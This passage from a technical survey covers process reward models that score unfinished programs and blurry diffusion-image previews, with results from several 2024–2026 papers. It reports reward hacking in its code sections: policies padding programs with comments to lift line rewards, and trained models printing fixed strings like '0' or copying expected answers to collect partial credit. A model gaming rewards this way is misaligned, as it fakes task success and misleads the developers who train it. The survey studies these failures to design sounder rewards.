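The first five lines will not run by themselves because the `if` has no body. With a placeholder body, they define `main` but never call it, so the program prints nothing and fails every test. If a call to `main` is also added, the program crashes at line 5 because `is_prime` is not defined. None of these failures is evidence of a mistake, since lines 6 to 10 supply the missing code. If line 3 wrongly set `total` to 1, the fragment would fail in the same ways.

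Some tools get around part of the problem. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a tool that closes a fragment's unfinished structure and passes the result to an ordinary compiler. This can reveal some fragments that no continuation could make valid, but no tool can check this exactly in general, and a program that compiles can still give wrong answers. *AgentExecutor* (2026) adds made-up definitions and values before a fragment so that as many of its lines as possible will run. With a stand-in for `is_prime`, line 5 would run, but the sum would depend on what the stand-in returned.

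A judge model can read the fragment instead of running it. The judge prompt in *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) instructs the model not to penalize missing code that could still follow and to answer "Correct" when in doubt. This prevents false alarms about `is_prime`, but it makes a "Correct" verdict weak evidence that line 3 is right.

### Finding the failing line by binary search

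Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained an early PRM for code that scores a program after every line. They trained it on hard labels based on up to 20 rollouts per prefix, with −1 instead of 0 for failure. A rollout succeeds if the finished program passes all the tests. Testing every line of a 16-line program, about the average length in their data, could take 320 rollouts, while binary search tests at most five prefixes and so needs at most 100.

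Suppose that line 6 of the example wrongly read `total += 1`, which counts the primes instead of adding them. The search would probably go as follows:

1. The midpoint of lines 1 to 10 is line 5. The policy completes the first five lines, and one completion passes the tests, so the search moves to lines 6 to 10.
2. The new midpoint is line 8. All 20 completions fail, so the search moves back to lines 6 and 7.
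3. The last midpoint is line 6. All 20 completions fail again, and the search ends.

Lines 1 to 5 get a label of +1, and lines 6 to 10 get −1.

The search tests only three of the ten lines because it assumes that if a prefix has no working completion, no longer prefix has one either. This is true, since any completion of the longer prefix would also complete the shorter one. But 20 failures show only that the policy did not find a working completion, and its chance of finding one can rise as well as fall as the prefix grows.

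On a hard problem, for example, the policy might succeed only 2% of the time from line 5, before the key idea appears, but 60% of the time from line 8. The probability that all 20 completions from line 5 fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If they do, the search would label everything from line 5 onwards as wrong without testing line 8. Reducing the risk of this mistake below 5% would take 149 completions from line 5.

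Like other hard labels, these can also be too lenient. Few Python prefixes are strictly unrecoverable, because the policy can redefine `main` later in the program, replacing the earlier version. Dai and colleagues say a label of −1 indicates "unrecoverable errors", but their procedure can't establish that.

The PRM learns to predict these labels with a squared-error loss. If p is the chance that a prefix is labeled +1, the ideal score is 2p − 1. A prefix with a 13% success probability, tested directly with 20 completions, has p = 1 − 0.87²⁰ = 0.94 and an ideal score of about +0.88. A score close to +1 therefore does not mean the policy will probably succeed.

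One of the team's examples suggests that a PRM can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. In a program for finding a strong password, binary search labeled the end of a helper function +1 but the next line, the header of a new function, −1. A header with no body is unlikely to ruin a program, so the negative label probably came from chance differences between rollouts. The trained PRM gave the header +0.87, and its score turned negative two lines later, where the function's main logic began. Label noise may average out over many programs, but a single example cannot show how often this happens.

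### Using line scores in training

Dai and colleagues used the PRM to train two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Doubao-Lite, a similar-sized model from ByteDance. The ordinary reward was 1 for a program that passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The PRM added a smaller reward for each line. In some runs, they also used the PRM to initialize the training algorithm's value function. HumanEval and MBPP contain mostly short Python problems, while LiveCodeBench contains competition problems.

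| Policy | Use of the PRM | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 73.8% | 62.4% | 27.5% |
| | line rewards | 76.0% | 63.4% | 28.5% |
| | line rewards and value function | 74.3% | 65.4% | 30.1% |
| Doubao-Lite | none | 65.1% | 61.9% | 28.2% |
| | line rewards | 70.0% | 62.1% | 28.9% |
| | line rewards and value function | 70.9% | 63.8% | 29.8% |

The PRM helped in every comparison in the table, though many of the gains were small. The gains came from responses longer than about 100 tokens. For shorter responses, the PRM had no effect or slightly hurt results.

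The gains also depended on which programs the PRM was trained on. The best version used only programs that failed their tests but had at least one prefix from which the policy could recover. With a PRM trained on all the data, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, below the 28.2% it reached without one. The full data included problems on which every program failed and the search found no prefix from which the policy could recover. Sound prefixes are most likely to be wrongly labeled −1 on such problems, which may explain part of the drop.

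The line rewards also encouraged padding. If each line of a ten-line program scores +0.9, the total is 9, and adding ten harmless lines with the same score doubles it. Dai and colleagues therefore divided the rewards by the number of lines. The policy could still raise its average reward by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code. For example, five lines at +0.9 and five at −0.7 average 0.10, but adding ten comments at +0.9 would raise the average to 0.50. To prevent this, the team labeled comments 0 when training the PRM.

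With that label, comments no longer help a program whose average is positive. But if a ten-line program averages −0.50, adding ten comments with a score of 0 raises the average to −0.25. So there is still some incentive to pad bad programs, and the PRM's weight is ten times as high for programs that fail their tests as for those that pass. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to use such scores only to supplement the final tests.

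### Scoring whole functions

In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) score a program after each function instead of each line. They prompt the policy to write the main function first and then the helper functions, each with a short description. In the prime-number example, the scorer would first see lines 1 to 7, which call `is_prime` before it has been written, so it has to judge whether the overall plan is sound without seeing all the parts.

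FunPRM learns from soft labels and tries to correct the rollout noise in them. Each label has an adjustable correction, and training repeats three steps:

1. The scorer takes one training step on the corrected labels.
2. The team measures its error on finished programs, for which the tests give reliable results.
3. The corrections move in the direction that would have made this error smaller.

For example, a sound main function may get a label of 0 because every rollout fails. Its label will then rise if a higher value helps the scorer recognise finished programs that work. This makes good use of the tests, but a correction can improve predictions for finished programs without moving the label closer to the prefix's true success probability.

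FunPRM was better than the other scorers at choosing among finished programs. When it picked one of eight programs from OpenAI's o4-mini, 80.9% of its choices solved the problem, compared with 77.1% for a single attempt and 79.4% for an outcome reward model. On larger tests with programs from four other models, its overall lead over the outcome reward model ranged from 0.7 to 4.2 percentage points.

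It is less clear that the function steps or the label correction produced this lead. Accuracy with o4-mini was 80.1% without the function steps and 80.2% without the label correction. Each result differs from the full method's by about one problem out of 131. The policy had also finished every program before FunPRM chose between them, so the results don't show whether its early scores could safely be used to stop generating a bad program.

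### Changing one line of a working program

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made labels without rollouts. They started from correct reference solutions and labeled every prefix positive. A language model then rewrote one line at a time, either to change what it did or to do the same thing in another way. The researchers put the new line back among the remaining reference lines and ran the tests, labeling the result positive if the program passed and negative if it failed. They then hid the later lines so that the scorer would learn from a prefix ending in the changed line.

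This needs only one set of tests per label, and the failure clearly comes from the changed line. But the label describes how that line works with one particular ending. If the rewrite changed line 3 from `total = 0` to `s = 0`, the program would crash at line 6, which still uses `total`, and the prefix would wrongly get a negative label. Rollouts would avoid this error because the policy could use `s` in the rest of the program.

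Weak tests can cause faulty code to be scored as correct. MBPP has only three tests per problem, and the team found that some faulty lines passed all three, so they used a language model to write more tests.

They then used the PRM to train CodeT5+, a small model with 770 million parameters. On MBPP with the extra tests, its success rate in one attempt rose from 18.0% to 18.7%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 80 attempts rose from 60.3% to 63.8%. When trained with a reward model for finished programs instead, it had a higher success rate in one attempt, 20.1%, but solved only 57.9% of problems in 80 attempts.

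### Where to cut

Scoring at line breaks provides many early scores, but some line breaks are poor places to judge a program. Line 5 of the example ends inside an open `if`, and a function header gives little indication of whether the body will work. Line breaks can also be hard to find. Qwen2.5 often combines a line break with the characters before it into a single token. Dai and colleagues therefore gave line rewards only at the 50 most common tokens that contained a line break, and lines with rarer endings received no reward.

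Scoring at function boundaries gives the scorer more complete units, but the scores come later. A mistake in line 3 of the example would not be scored until line 7. Some solutions to hard problems in the FunPRM tests had only one function, so their first score came when the program was finished. A score at that point can still help choose among finished programs, but it comes too late to save computation by stopping early.

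The order of the functions matters too. If the policy writes `main` first, the scorer has the plan early, but almost nothing can run until the helper exists. If it writes `is_prime` first, tests could run on that helper before the policy writes the rest. However, benchmarks usually test only the whole program, so each helper would need its own tests.

### Measurements on code prefixes

Direct evidence of accuracy is very limited. Ye and colleagues tested their PRM on 1,119 prefixes and report 76% accuracy, compared with 56% for always answering "positive". The PRM correctly classified 84% of the positive prefixes but only 65% of the negative ones, so it missed about a third of the changes that broke a program. These figures measure agreement with the team's own mutation labels, which may include errors. The prefixes came from reference solutions to 374 simple problems and altered versions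 of those solutions, not from programs that a policy wrote.

*StepCodeReasoner* (2026) tested a related skill, judging statements about a program's state partway through its execution. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right 64.8% of the time and GPT-4o 72.6%. But the programs were complete, so the results don't show how well either model would judge an unfinished one.

Dai and colleagues and the FunPRM paper report only how many finished programs pass, not how accurate their scores are on prefixes. None of the studies discussed here measures how well a code scorer is calibrated on prefixes, or compares its rankings with success rates from a separate set of rollouts. Park and colleagues ran such a test in mathematics. It should be easier to run for code than for most other outputs, because a computer can check every rollout.

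Scoring incomplete programs is harder because few scorers are public. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, looked for a code process reward model (PRM) with released weights, a licence and evidence that it could score the steps of a function, and found none. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of hidden text over several steps. For code, they used the model's own confidence to choose which of 16 partial programs to continue.

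The usual method tends to delete partial programs with low confidence and copy those with high confidence. With a gentler method that kept more of the low-confidence programs, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 48.8% to 67.1% with one model and from 48.2% to 56.1% with another. The gains on MBPP were only 2.2 and 0.8 points. In all these tests, a reward model chose the final program. The HumanEval results suggest that low early confidence was a poor reason to delete a program, but they don't measure the accuracy of trained code scorers.

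Coding agents are a separate case because a monitor can use their commands and test results as well as their code. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), a learned rule for restarting agents beat random restarts by up to about 2 points. The gain came from choosing which tasks to restart, not from recognising the worse attempts at the same task.

### Partial credit for finished programs that fail

A score for an unfinished program predicts how the finished program will do, whereas partial credit rewards a finished program that has already failed its tests. Partial credit is meant to give the policy something to learn from when it almost never succeeds, but the policy may learn to get that credit without solving the problem.

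Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Agnostics* by training Qwen3-4B to solve competition problems in the programming language Lua. A program that passed every test earned a reward of 1. In two of the training runs, a program that finished without an error but gave wrong output earned 0.2.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
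| Full credit only | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| Partial credit, run 1 | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| Partial credit, run 2 | 20.16% | 15.62% |

Both columns count only programs that pass every test. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full reward. The models often called their answer a "draft" and wrote a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" instead of solving the problem.

On a hard problem, a program that just prints "0" can have a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt. Suppose a program earns 1 if it passes, 0.2 if it runs but gives the wrong output, and 0 if it crashes. If a genuine attempt passes 5% of the time, gives the wrong output 60% of the time and crashes otherwise, its expected reward is 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.2, or 0.17. Printing "0" never crashes, so it earns at least 0.20.

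The lower scores on LiveCodeBench are weak evidence by themselves, because ordinary runs with the same settings ranged from 19.87% to 23.00%. The drop on the Codeforces problems is much larger, and the fixed strings show how the models were earning partial credit. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem. The models were then likely to copy the expected answers into their programs, so the team kept the all-or-nothing reward.

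*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding valid syntax alone changed two ordinary language models only slightly but lowered a diffusion model's accuracy on every benchmark. On HumanEval, the diffusion model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 49.4%.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, are more positive about partial credit. The part of their reward that measures whether a program works gives 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. In their best run, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60%. But they tested only 20 problems, and only one program passed any tests. Under their scheme, a program that only prints "0" would earn at least 0.6 for this part of the reward, three times the partial credit in the Agnostics experiment.

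## Finished-image scorers reading blurry previews

An image generator can show a complete picture at any step, whereas an unfinished program usually cannot run. This preview is an estimate of the finished image, so a scorer built for finished images can be applied to it. But early previews are blurry, and popular reward models rank them poorly, sometimes hardly better than chance. Some researchers think the previews contain too little information, while others think the scorers fail to use the information that is there. For the number and position of objects, recent evidence mostly supports the second explanation.

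### How a generator makes a preview

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes each image with random noise, and the model learns to predict that noise from the mixture and the text prompt. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often in 20 to 50 steps. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so different seeds lead to different pictures. Many models work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels.

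The noisy state at step t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 for a clean image to almost 0 for pure noise. Putting the network's noise prediction ε̂ into this equation and solving for the clean image gives the preview:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t.

Flow models, which include many newer generators, mix an image x₀ with noise ε along a straight line, x = (1 − σ)x₀ + σε, where σ is the noise level. Their network predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀, and the preview is x − σv. Suppose one pixel has a true value of 0.9, the noise is −0.5 and σ is 0.8. The noisy value is −0.22 and the true velocity is −1.4, so a perfect prediction gives a preview of −0.22 + 0.8 × 1.4, or 0.90. If the network predicts −1.0, the preview is 0.58, an error of 0.32. The same velocity error at σ = 0.1 would cause a preview error of only 0.04.

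Even an ideal network makes such mistakes early on, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy state. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, gives the average of those images, weighted by their probability:

E[x₀ | x_t] = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t.

Here p(x_t) is the probability density of noisy states, and ∇ log p(x_t) points in the direction in which that density rises fastest. An ideal network's noise prediction equals −√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(x_t), so its preview equals this average. Early previews are blurry because they average over many different pictures.

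### The reward of an average image

A search needs V, the expected reward of the finished image. Scoring the preview gives something else:

V = E[r(x₀) | x_t], but the preview's score = r(E[x₀ | x_t]).

The preview is an average of the possible finished images, so its score can differ from V, the average of those images' rewards. Suppose the prompt is "a grey cat on a sofa" and three candidates have reached the same step.

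| Candidate | Equally likely finished images | V | Preview | Preview's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a good grey cat on the left (0.9) or on the right (0.9) | 0.90 | two faint cats | 0.30 |
| B | one badly drawn grey cat (0.6) | 0.60 | the same cat | 0.60 |
| C | a black cat (0.2) or a white cat (0.2) in the same place | 0.20 | a grey cat | 0.80 |

The preview scores rank the candidates in the reverse of the correct order. A blurry blend of two images can look bad when both images are good, or good when both are bad.

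The difference between the average reward and the reward of the average is called the Jensen gap. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) derives a limit on it for smooth functions:

E[r(x₀)] − r(E[x₀]) ≤ (L/2) · tr(Σ),

where L limits how quickly the reward's slope can change and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the possible images. If an "image" is a single number that is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the reward is its square, the average reward is 1 but the average image scores 0. L is 2 and the variance is 1, so the limit is also 1. As denoising narrows the range of possible images, the limit shrinks towards zero. *VaLoP* (2026) likewise finds that the error vanishes at low noise and can be large while several distinct kinds of image are still possible.

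The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that a larger sample does not remove this error, because the preview replaces a distribution with its mean. Averaging the rewards of several rollouts would avoid the error, but would use up the computation that early scoring is supposed to save.

The gap also exists for deterministic samplers. The seed fixes the finished image from the start, so V is the reward of that one image. But the network still estimates the clean image in one step instead of running the sampler to the end, so the preview remains an average over images that fit the current noise.

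The effect shows up in practice. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, *VaLoP* tested DPS, a method that nudges the noisy state to improve the preview's score. One nudge raised the reward less than half as much at high noise as at low noise.

Some generators produce blurrier previews than others. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) reports that early previews often look unlike any real image, and gets better estimates from a consistency model, which is trained to go directly from noise to a clean image. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, describe even the early previews as highly accurate when the generator is trained to produce an image in only a few steps.

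### Too blurry early, too alike late

The case that blurry images cause the unreliable scores comes largely from *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Show-o, which generates an image by filling in tokens over 18 steps. Its intermediate images are blurry because the model has settled only some regions, not because of Tweedie averaging, but they pose a similar problem for a scorer.

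The team asked the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision whether an image accurately represented the prompt, and used its probability of "yes" as the score. The model served as an outcome reward model (ORM) when it picked the highest-scoring of 20 finished images, and as a process reward model (PRM) when it scored the candidates at each step and generation continued from the top one. The team evaluated the results on GenEval, a set of 553 prompts for which an object detector checks whether each image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions.

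| GenEval prompts | No selection | Fine-tuned ORM | Fine-tuned PRM | PARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Colours | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Overall | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The outcome reward model, which scores finished images, raised the overall score by 10 points, while the process reward model (PRM), which scores intermediate ones, raised it by only 2. Guo and colleagues explain that early images are too blurry for the PRM to interpret, while late ones are too alike to tell apart. Without fine-tuning, the same scorer raised the score to 0.61 when it judged finished images but did not raise it when it judged intermediate ones.

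Two features of the experiment probably contributed. The hard labels were lenient, marking an unfinished image "yes" if any of four completions was right, so they gave little information about which of two promising images was better. The search also continued from a single candidate after each step, so all later candidates shared most of their history and would look alike however good the scorer was. The ORM instead chose among 20 images that had developed separately.

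PARM, the last column in the table, is the team's remedy. It first judges whether an intermediate image is clear enough to assess, and if not, it waits for the next step. Once the image is clear, PARM predicts whether it can lead to a good picture and drops the candidate if the answer is "no". It then picks the best of the remaining finished images. If it has dropped every candidate, it picks the one with the lowest probability of "no".

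Show-o usually produces its first clear image between steps 8 and 12, so the team trained the clarity check by labelling steps before 10 "no" and steps after 11 "yes". They trained the success prediction on images from after step 11, each labelled with the outcome of its own run instead of the lenient four-completion labels.

PARM beat the fine-tuned ORM by 4 points overall and by 12 on prompts that give two objects different colours. Waiting for a clear image may not explain the whole gain, because PARM also had more training examples (400,000 against 288,000), and its early judgment of each image is a second check that could correct mistakes in the final choice. Without retraining, PARM also improved two generators that produce image tokens in a fixed order. It raised LlamaGen's score from 0.32 to 0.46 and Janus-Pro's from 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.39 and 0.89 for the ORM.

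### Pruning seeds with an ordinary reward model

Guimarães and Perona (2026) found in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* that an unmodified scorer can be useful on previews. They used ImageReward, a reward model trained on people's preferences between finished images. Their method starts from eight seeds, keeps the four with the best previews after 25% of the steps, and keeps two of those after 50%. It finishes both and picks the better one. The denoising takes as much compute as generating four full images (8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 = 4), the same as best-of-4.

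The researchers also asked people whether each picture matched its prompt. The last two columns give the share of pictures that a majority of three raters accepted.

| Generator | GenEval: one image | Best-of-4 | Pruning | People: best-of-4 | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.434 | 0.542 | 0.574 | 59.4% | 62.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.529 | 0.629 | 0.645 | 68.2% | 71.3% |
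| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.713 | 0.747 | 0.747 | 83.1% | 84.1% |

Pruning beat best-of-4 on GenEval with the two older generators and tied it with the newest. Pruning also scored higher in all three human comparisons, but only by one to three points. Each human-evaluation score comes from 553 pictures, so differences that small could easily be chance.

Even the tie suggests that the preview scores contain information. If ImageReward ranked previews at random, the method would finish two random candidates and do no better than best-of-2. The candidate that ImageReward would eventually rate highest survived pruning 80% of the time when eight candidates were cut to four, and 90% when four were cut to two, compared with 50% for random pruning. ImageReward's early scores therefore agree with its final scores, but the final scores may favour a wrong picture.

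Previews need no extra runs of the generator, but the system still has to decode and score them. With Stable Diffusion XL, pruning took 13.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 12.5 seconds for best-of-4 and 23.9 seconds for finishing all eight seeds.

### Asking specific questions about a preview

*Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also scores previews, but with a different scorer. It uses Jev, a commercial vision-language model that answers questions about an image by giving a probability for each allowed answer. Jev was not trained on previews for this purpose.

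Keystone turns each prompt into questions about objects, numbers, colours and positions. For "a photo of four bananas", the questions are whether there are exactly four bananas and whether there are five or more. If Jev gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.3, the scores are 0.8 and 0.7, because the correct answer to the second question is no. The image gets the lower score, 0.7, since one wrong part is enough to fail the prompt. For positions, Jev also draws a box around each object, and a formula compares the boxes.

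The team generated eight candidate images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They selected pairs in which GenEval's detector marked one finished image right and the other wrong, and counted how often each scorer scored the right one higher. They chose their settings on the development prompts. All previews come from step 8 of 40.

| Kind of prompt | ImageReward: preview | ImageReward: finished | Keystone: preview | Keystone: finished | Test prompts: ImageReward preview | Test prompts: Keystone preview |
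|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 52% | 72% | 86% | 93% | 61% | 84% |
| Position | 57% | 66% | 87% | 97% | 54% | 79% |
| Two objects | 61% | – | 73% | – | 61% | 69% |
| Colours | 52% | 63% | 62% | 68% | 60% | 67% |
| Colours of two objects | 48% | – | 57% | – | 55% | 60% |

Keystone judged counts and positions better from a blurry preview than ImageReward did from the finished picture, so the preview must already contain most of the information needed. Other ordinary scorers did less badly than ImageReward at counting. On the development previews, HPSv2.1, another preference model, reached 66%, and VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture matches the prompt, reached 74%.

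The 52% probably understates ImageReward's accuracy. The development set had only 54 counting prompts, and ImageReward reached 61% on the test prompts, though that is still 23 points below Keystone.

Colour is the main exception. Keystone was no better at judging colours on development previews than ImageReward was on finished pictures. Blur explains only part of this, since Keystone's accuracy rose by 6 points when it scored finished pictures. Most of the remaining errors must come from something else, such as borderline colours on which Jev and GenEval's detector disagree.

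#### Which part of Keystone helps

Most of the improvement comes from using a different model rather than from asking detailed questions. Averaged across prompt types, ImageReward ordered 56% of test pairs correctly and HPSv2.1 ordered 57%. Jev reached 67% when it answered one general question about whether the preview showed everything in the prompt, and 70% when it answered the specific questions. Other general models also did well with yes-or-no versions of the specific questions. On a quarter of the test images, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B both reached 67%, compared with 71% for Jev.

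The better scores also improved searches. Using a pruning schedule much like Guimarães and Perona's, Keystone raised the GenEval score from 0.68 for one image to 0.82, with about as much compute as generating 3.6 full images. Best-of-4 with ImageReward reached 0.75. When Fan and colleagues reran progressive seed pruning and changed only the scorer, from ImageReward to Keystone, the GenEval score rose from 0.75 to 0.82.

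An adaptive version ran one candidate to step 16 and finished it if its score was at least 0.85. Otherwise, it ran five more seeds to the same step and finished the best of the six. This reached 0.80 and used, on average, as much compute as generating 1.8 full images.

Some of Keystone's lead comes from its similarity to GenEval's own scoring. Its questions follow the same categories, and it uses GenEval's formula for positions. To test how much this mattered, the team ran the same searches on two other benchmarks that use different metrics. Averaged over four generators, pruning with Keystone beat best-of-4 with the strongest other scorer by about 6 points on GenEval, 3 on T2I-CompBench and 1 on GenAI-Bench. The advantage remained on the other two benchmarks but was much smaller.

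The cost figures also leave out the judge, Jev. Pruning needs 14 calls to Jev, which together cost less than a tenth of a cent. But the median call took 8.4 seconds, and the search has to wait for three rounds of calls. That could add 25 seconds or more, about as long as some generators take to make several pictures.

#### When the outcome is settled

Fan and colleagues argue that scoring early previews works because the first steps decide the layout. To test this, they used a ten-step version of the sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. In each of 40 groups, six copies of an image shared all their noise except at one step. When the noise differed at the first step, the copies received different GenEval verdicts in 29 groups. The count was 26 for the second step and at most 17 for each of steps 3 to 7.

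The early steps matter most, but 17 out of 40 is still a lot, so a score taken after the second step cannot be fully reliable with this kind of sampler. With the deterministic sampler used in the searches, the seed determines the outcome, and the only uncertainty is how soon a scorer can recognise it.

Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, found a similar pattern when they used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how closely previews matched their prompts. The match improved steeply during the first 10% to 20% of denoising and then levelled off. The turning point came at 11% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 21% for FLUX.2-dev, so a fixed step number may be late enough for one generator and too early for another.

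### Missing information or a poor reader

Guo and colleagues and Fan and colleagues tested different images, so their findings can differ without contradicting each other. Show-o's early images have unresolved regions, and no scorer can count objects that have not appeared yet. A diffusion preview covers the whole picture from the start, and its layout is often in place by step 8 of 40. Fan and colleagues claim that the judge, not the image, limited early scoring. This is well supported for counts and positions in such previews, but it does not extend to every generator or every step.

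The success of progressive seed pruning complicates the claim that ordinary scorers cannot judge previews. Fan and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how useful each scorer's early scores are. Pruning eight candidates to two at random would match best-of-2, while pruning with perfect foresight of the scorer's final choice would match best-of-8. The table compares these two benchmarks with actual pruning, all with the same scorer and generator.

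| Scorer | Random pruning (best-of-2) | Pruning by previews | All eight finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.724 | 0.751 | 0.767 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.719 | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| VQAScore | 0.727 | 0.766 | 0.780 |
| Keystone with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.741 | 0.808 | 0.819 |
| Keystone with Jev | 0.744 | 0.819 | 0.820 |

Scoring previews with ImageReward delivered about 60% of the gain available from finishing all eight pictures, while Keystone with Jev delivered almost all of it. Most of Keystone's lead over ImageReward remains when both score only finished pictures (0.820 against 0.767), so much of ImageReward's weakness is in judging correctness, even without blur.

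Using HPSv2.1 to prune blurry previews worked better than using it to choose among all eight finished pictures. One possible reason is that blurry previews show little besides layout, so style and detail have less influence on the scores.

Preference models were not designed to check facts about a picture. Yu and Lu compared PickScore, another preference model, with GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval, on over 300,000 finished images. For pairs made from the same prompt, the two agreed on the better picture only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, depending on the generator. A scorer that agrees with GenEval 2 this rarely would do poorly even on perfectly sharp previews.

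In another experiment by Fan and colleagues, two scorers were only one or two percentage points less accurate on blurry previews than on finished pictures. The experiment used a smaller generator, Sana-0.6B, and took the previews at step 8 of 20. On counting and two-object prompts, ImageReward ordered 64.7% of pairs correctly from previews and 65.8% from finished pictures. For HPSv2.1, the figures were 64.1% and 66.1%.

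*PreviewDiff* (2026) adds evidence that general vision-language models can read previews. Its judge criticises each preview in words, and the system then edits the prompt and continues from there. With the same amount of computation, this method did better than choosing among finished images or searching with a single numerical score.

None of this helps with details that are not in the preview yet. Guimarães and Perona expect early pruning to help less when the goal is aesthetic quality, because fine detail forms late. A preview may also omit information that the generator already has. Three recent methods don't need a preview that looks like a finished picture. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) found a strong correlation between a finished picture's quality and the generator's early attention maps, which record how each part of the image relates to the words of the prompt. *Toward Early Quality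 Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) trains a small predictor on other internal activations, and *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (2025) retrains CLIP's image encoder on noisy states.

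## Image scorers trained on noisy states

Developers can improve early image scoring by changing the questions, as Keystone does, or by training the scorer on unfinished images. Researchers have trained scorers on blurry previews, on the noisy states used to make those previews, and on the generator's internal signals. Training on previews improves early rankings, and scorers that use noisy states stay fairly accurate until the noise becomes heavy. But several of these scorers learn to predict another scorer's rating of the finished image, so they also learn its mistakes.

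### The bias towards cartoons

An image generator forms a picture's large shapes and colours first and its fine detail last. Yu, Song and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models* (2026) that this order misleads scorers trained on finished pictures. Suppose two candidates for "a raccoon in a hat, surrounded by mist" are 60% done. The one that will be a flat cartoon with bold outlines already looks almost finished in preview, while the one that will be a detailed painting is still a blur. A scorer that has learned to link sharp edges with quality will rate the cartoon higher, and the search will drop the painting before its detail appears.

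The team shows this bias with example pictures and does not count how often it occurs. But it does measure how well early scores agree with final ones. The test used 20 pictures for each of 100 prompts, which the generator FLUX.1-dev made in 35 steps. The measure was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

At step 7, τ was 0.258. If there were no ties, the early and final scores ranked about 63% of pairs in the same order, (1 + τ)/2, compared with 50% by chance.

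### Training on the final score

Yu and colleagues' remedy is noise-aware reward fine-tuning (NARF), which teaches a scorer to predict its own final score from a preview:

1. The generator makes four pictures for each of 5,000 prompts, and the system saves previews along the way.
2. The original scorer rates each finished picture, and every preview of that picture gets this rating as its label.
3. The scorer learns to predict the label, with a squared-error loss. Training starts on nearly clean previews and moves to noisier ones, saving a separate version of the scorer for each of steps 21, 14 and 7.

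No person has to label anything, because the blurred painting gets the finished painting's high score. The scorer can then learn which kinds of blur turn into good pictures.

| Step (of 35) | τ: original | τ: NARF | Pairs in the same order: original | NARF | Best candidate kept: original | NARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.258 | 0.410 | 63% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| 14 | 0.521 | 0.645 | 76% | 82% | 86% | 92% |
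| 21 | 0.693 | 0.736 | 85% | 87% | 94% | 96% |

The last two columns show how often the candidate with the highest final score survives pruning, averaged over searches that keep between 10% and 90% of candidates. Random pruning would keep that candidate half the time. NARF helps most at step 7, where the original scorer is weakest, but it still misorders nearly three in ten pairs.

Most of this gain comes from training on previews. Fine-tuning on them raised τ at step 7 from 0.258 to 0.396, even without gradually moving to noisier images or making the training pictures more varied. When the training pictures were more varied, the gradual schedule made almost no difference to τ (0.417 without it and 0.410 with it), though it kept the best candidate slightly more often.

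The team then used NARF in a search that drops half of the remaining candidates after steps 7, 14, 21 and 28. The average candidate uses about 39% of the computation of a full run, so the budget for six finished pictures covers about 15 candidates. Every search in the table below has this budget. Each column is a separate experiment, and the same scorer both guides the search and measures the result. Repel, the team's method for producing varied pictures, pushes apart similar internal features of different candidates during the first steps.

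| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
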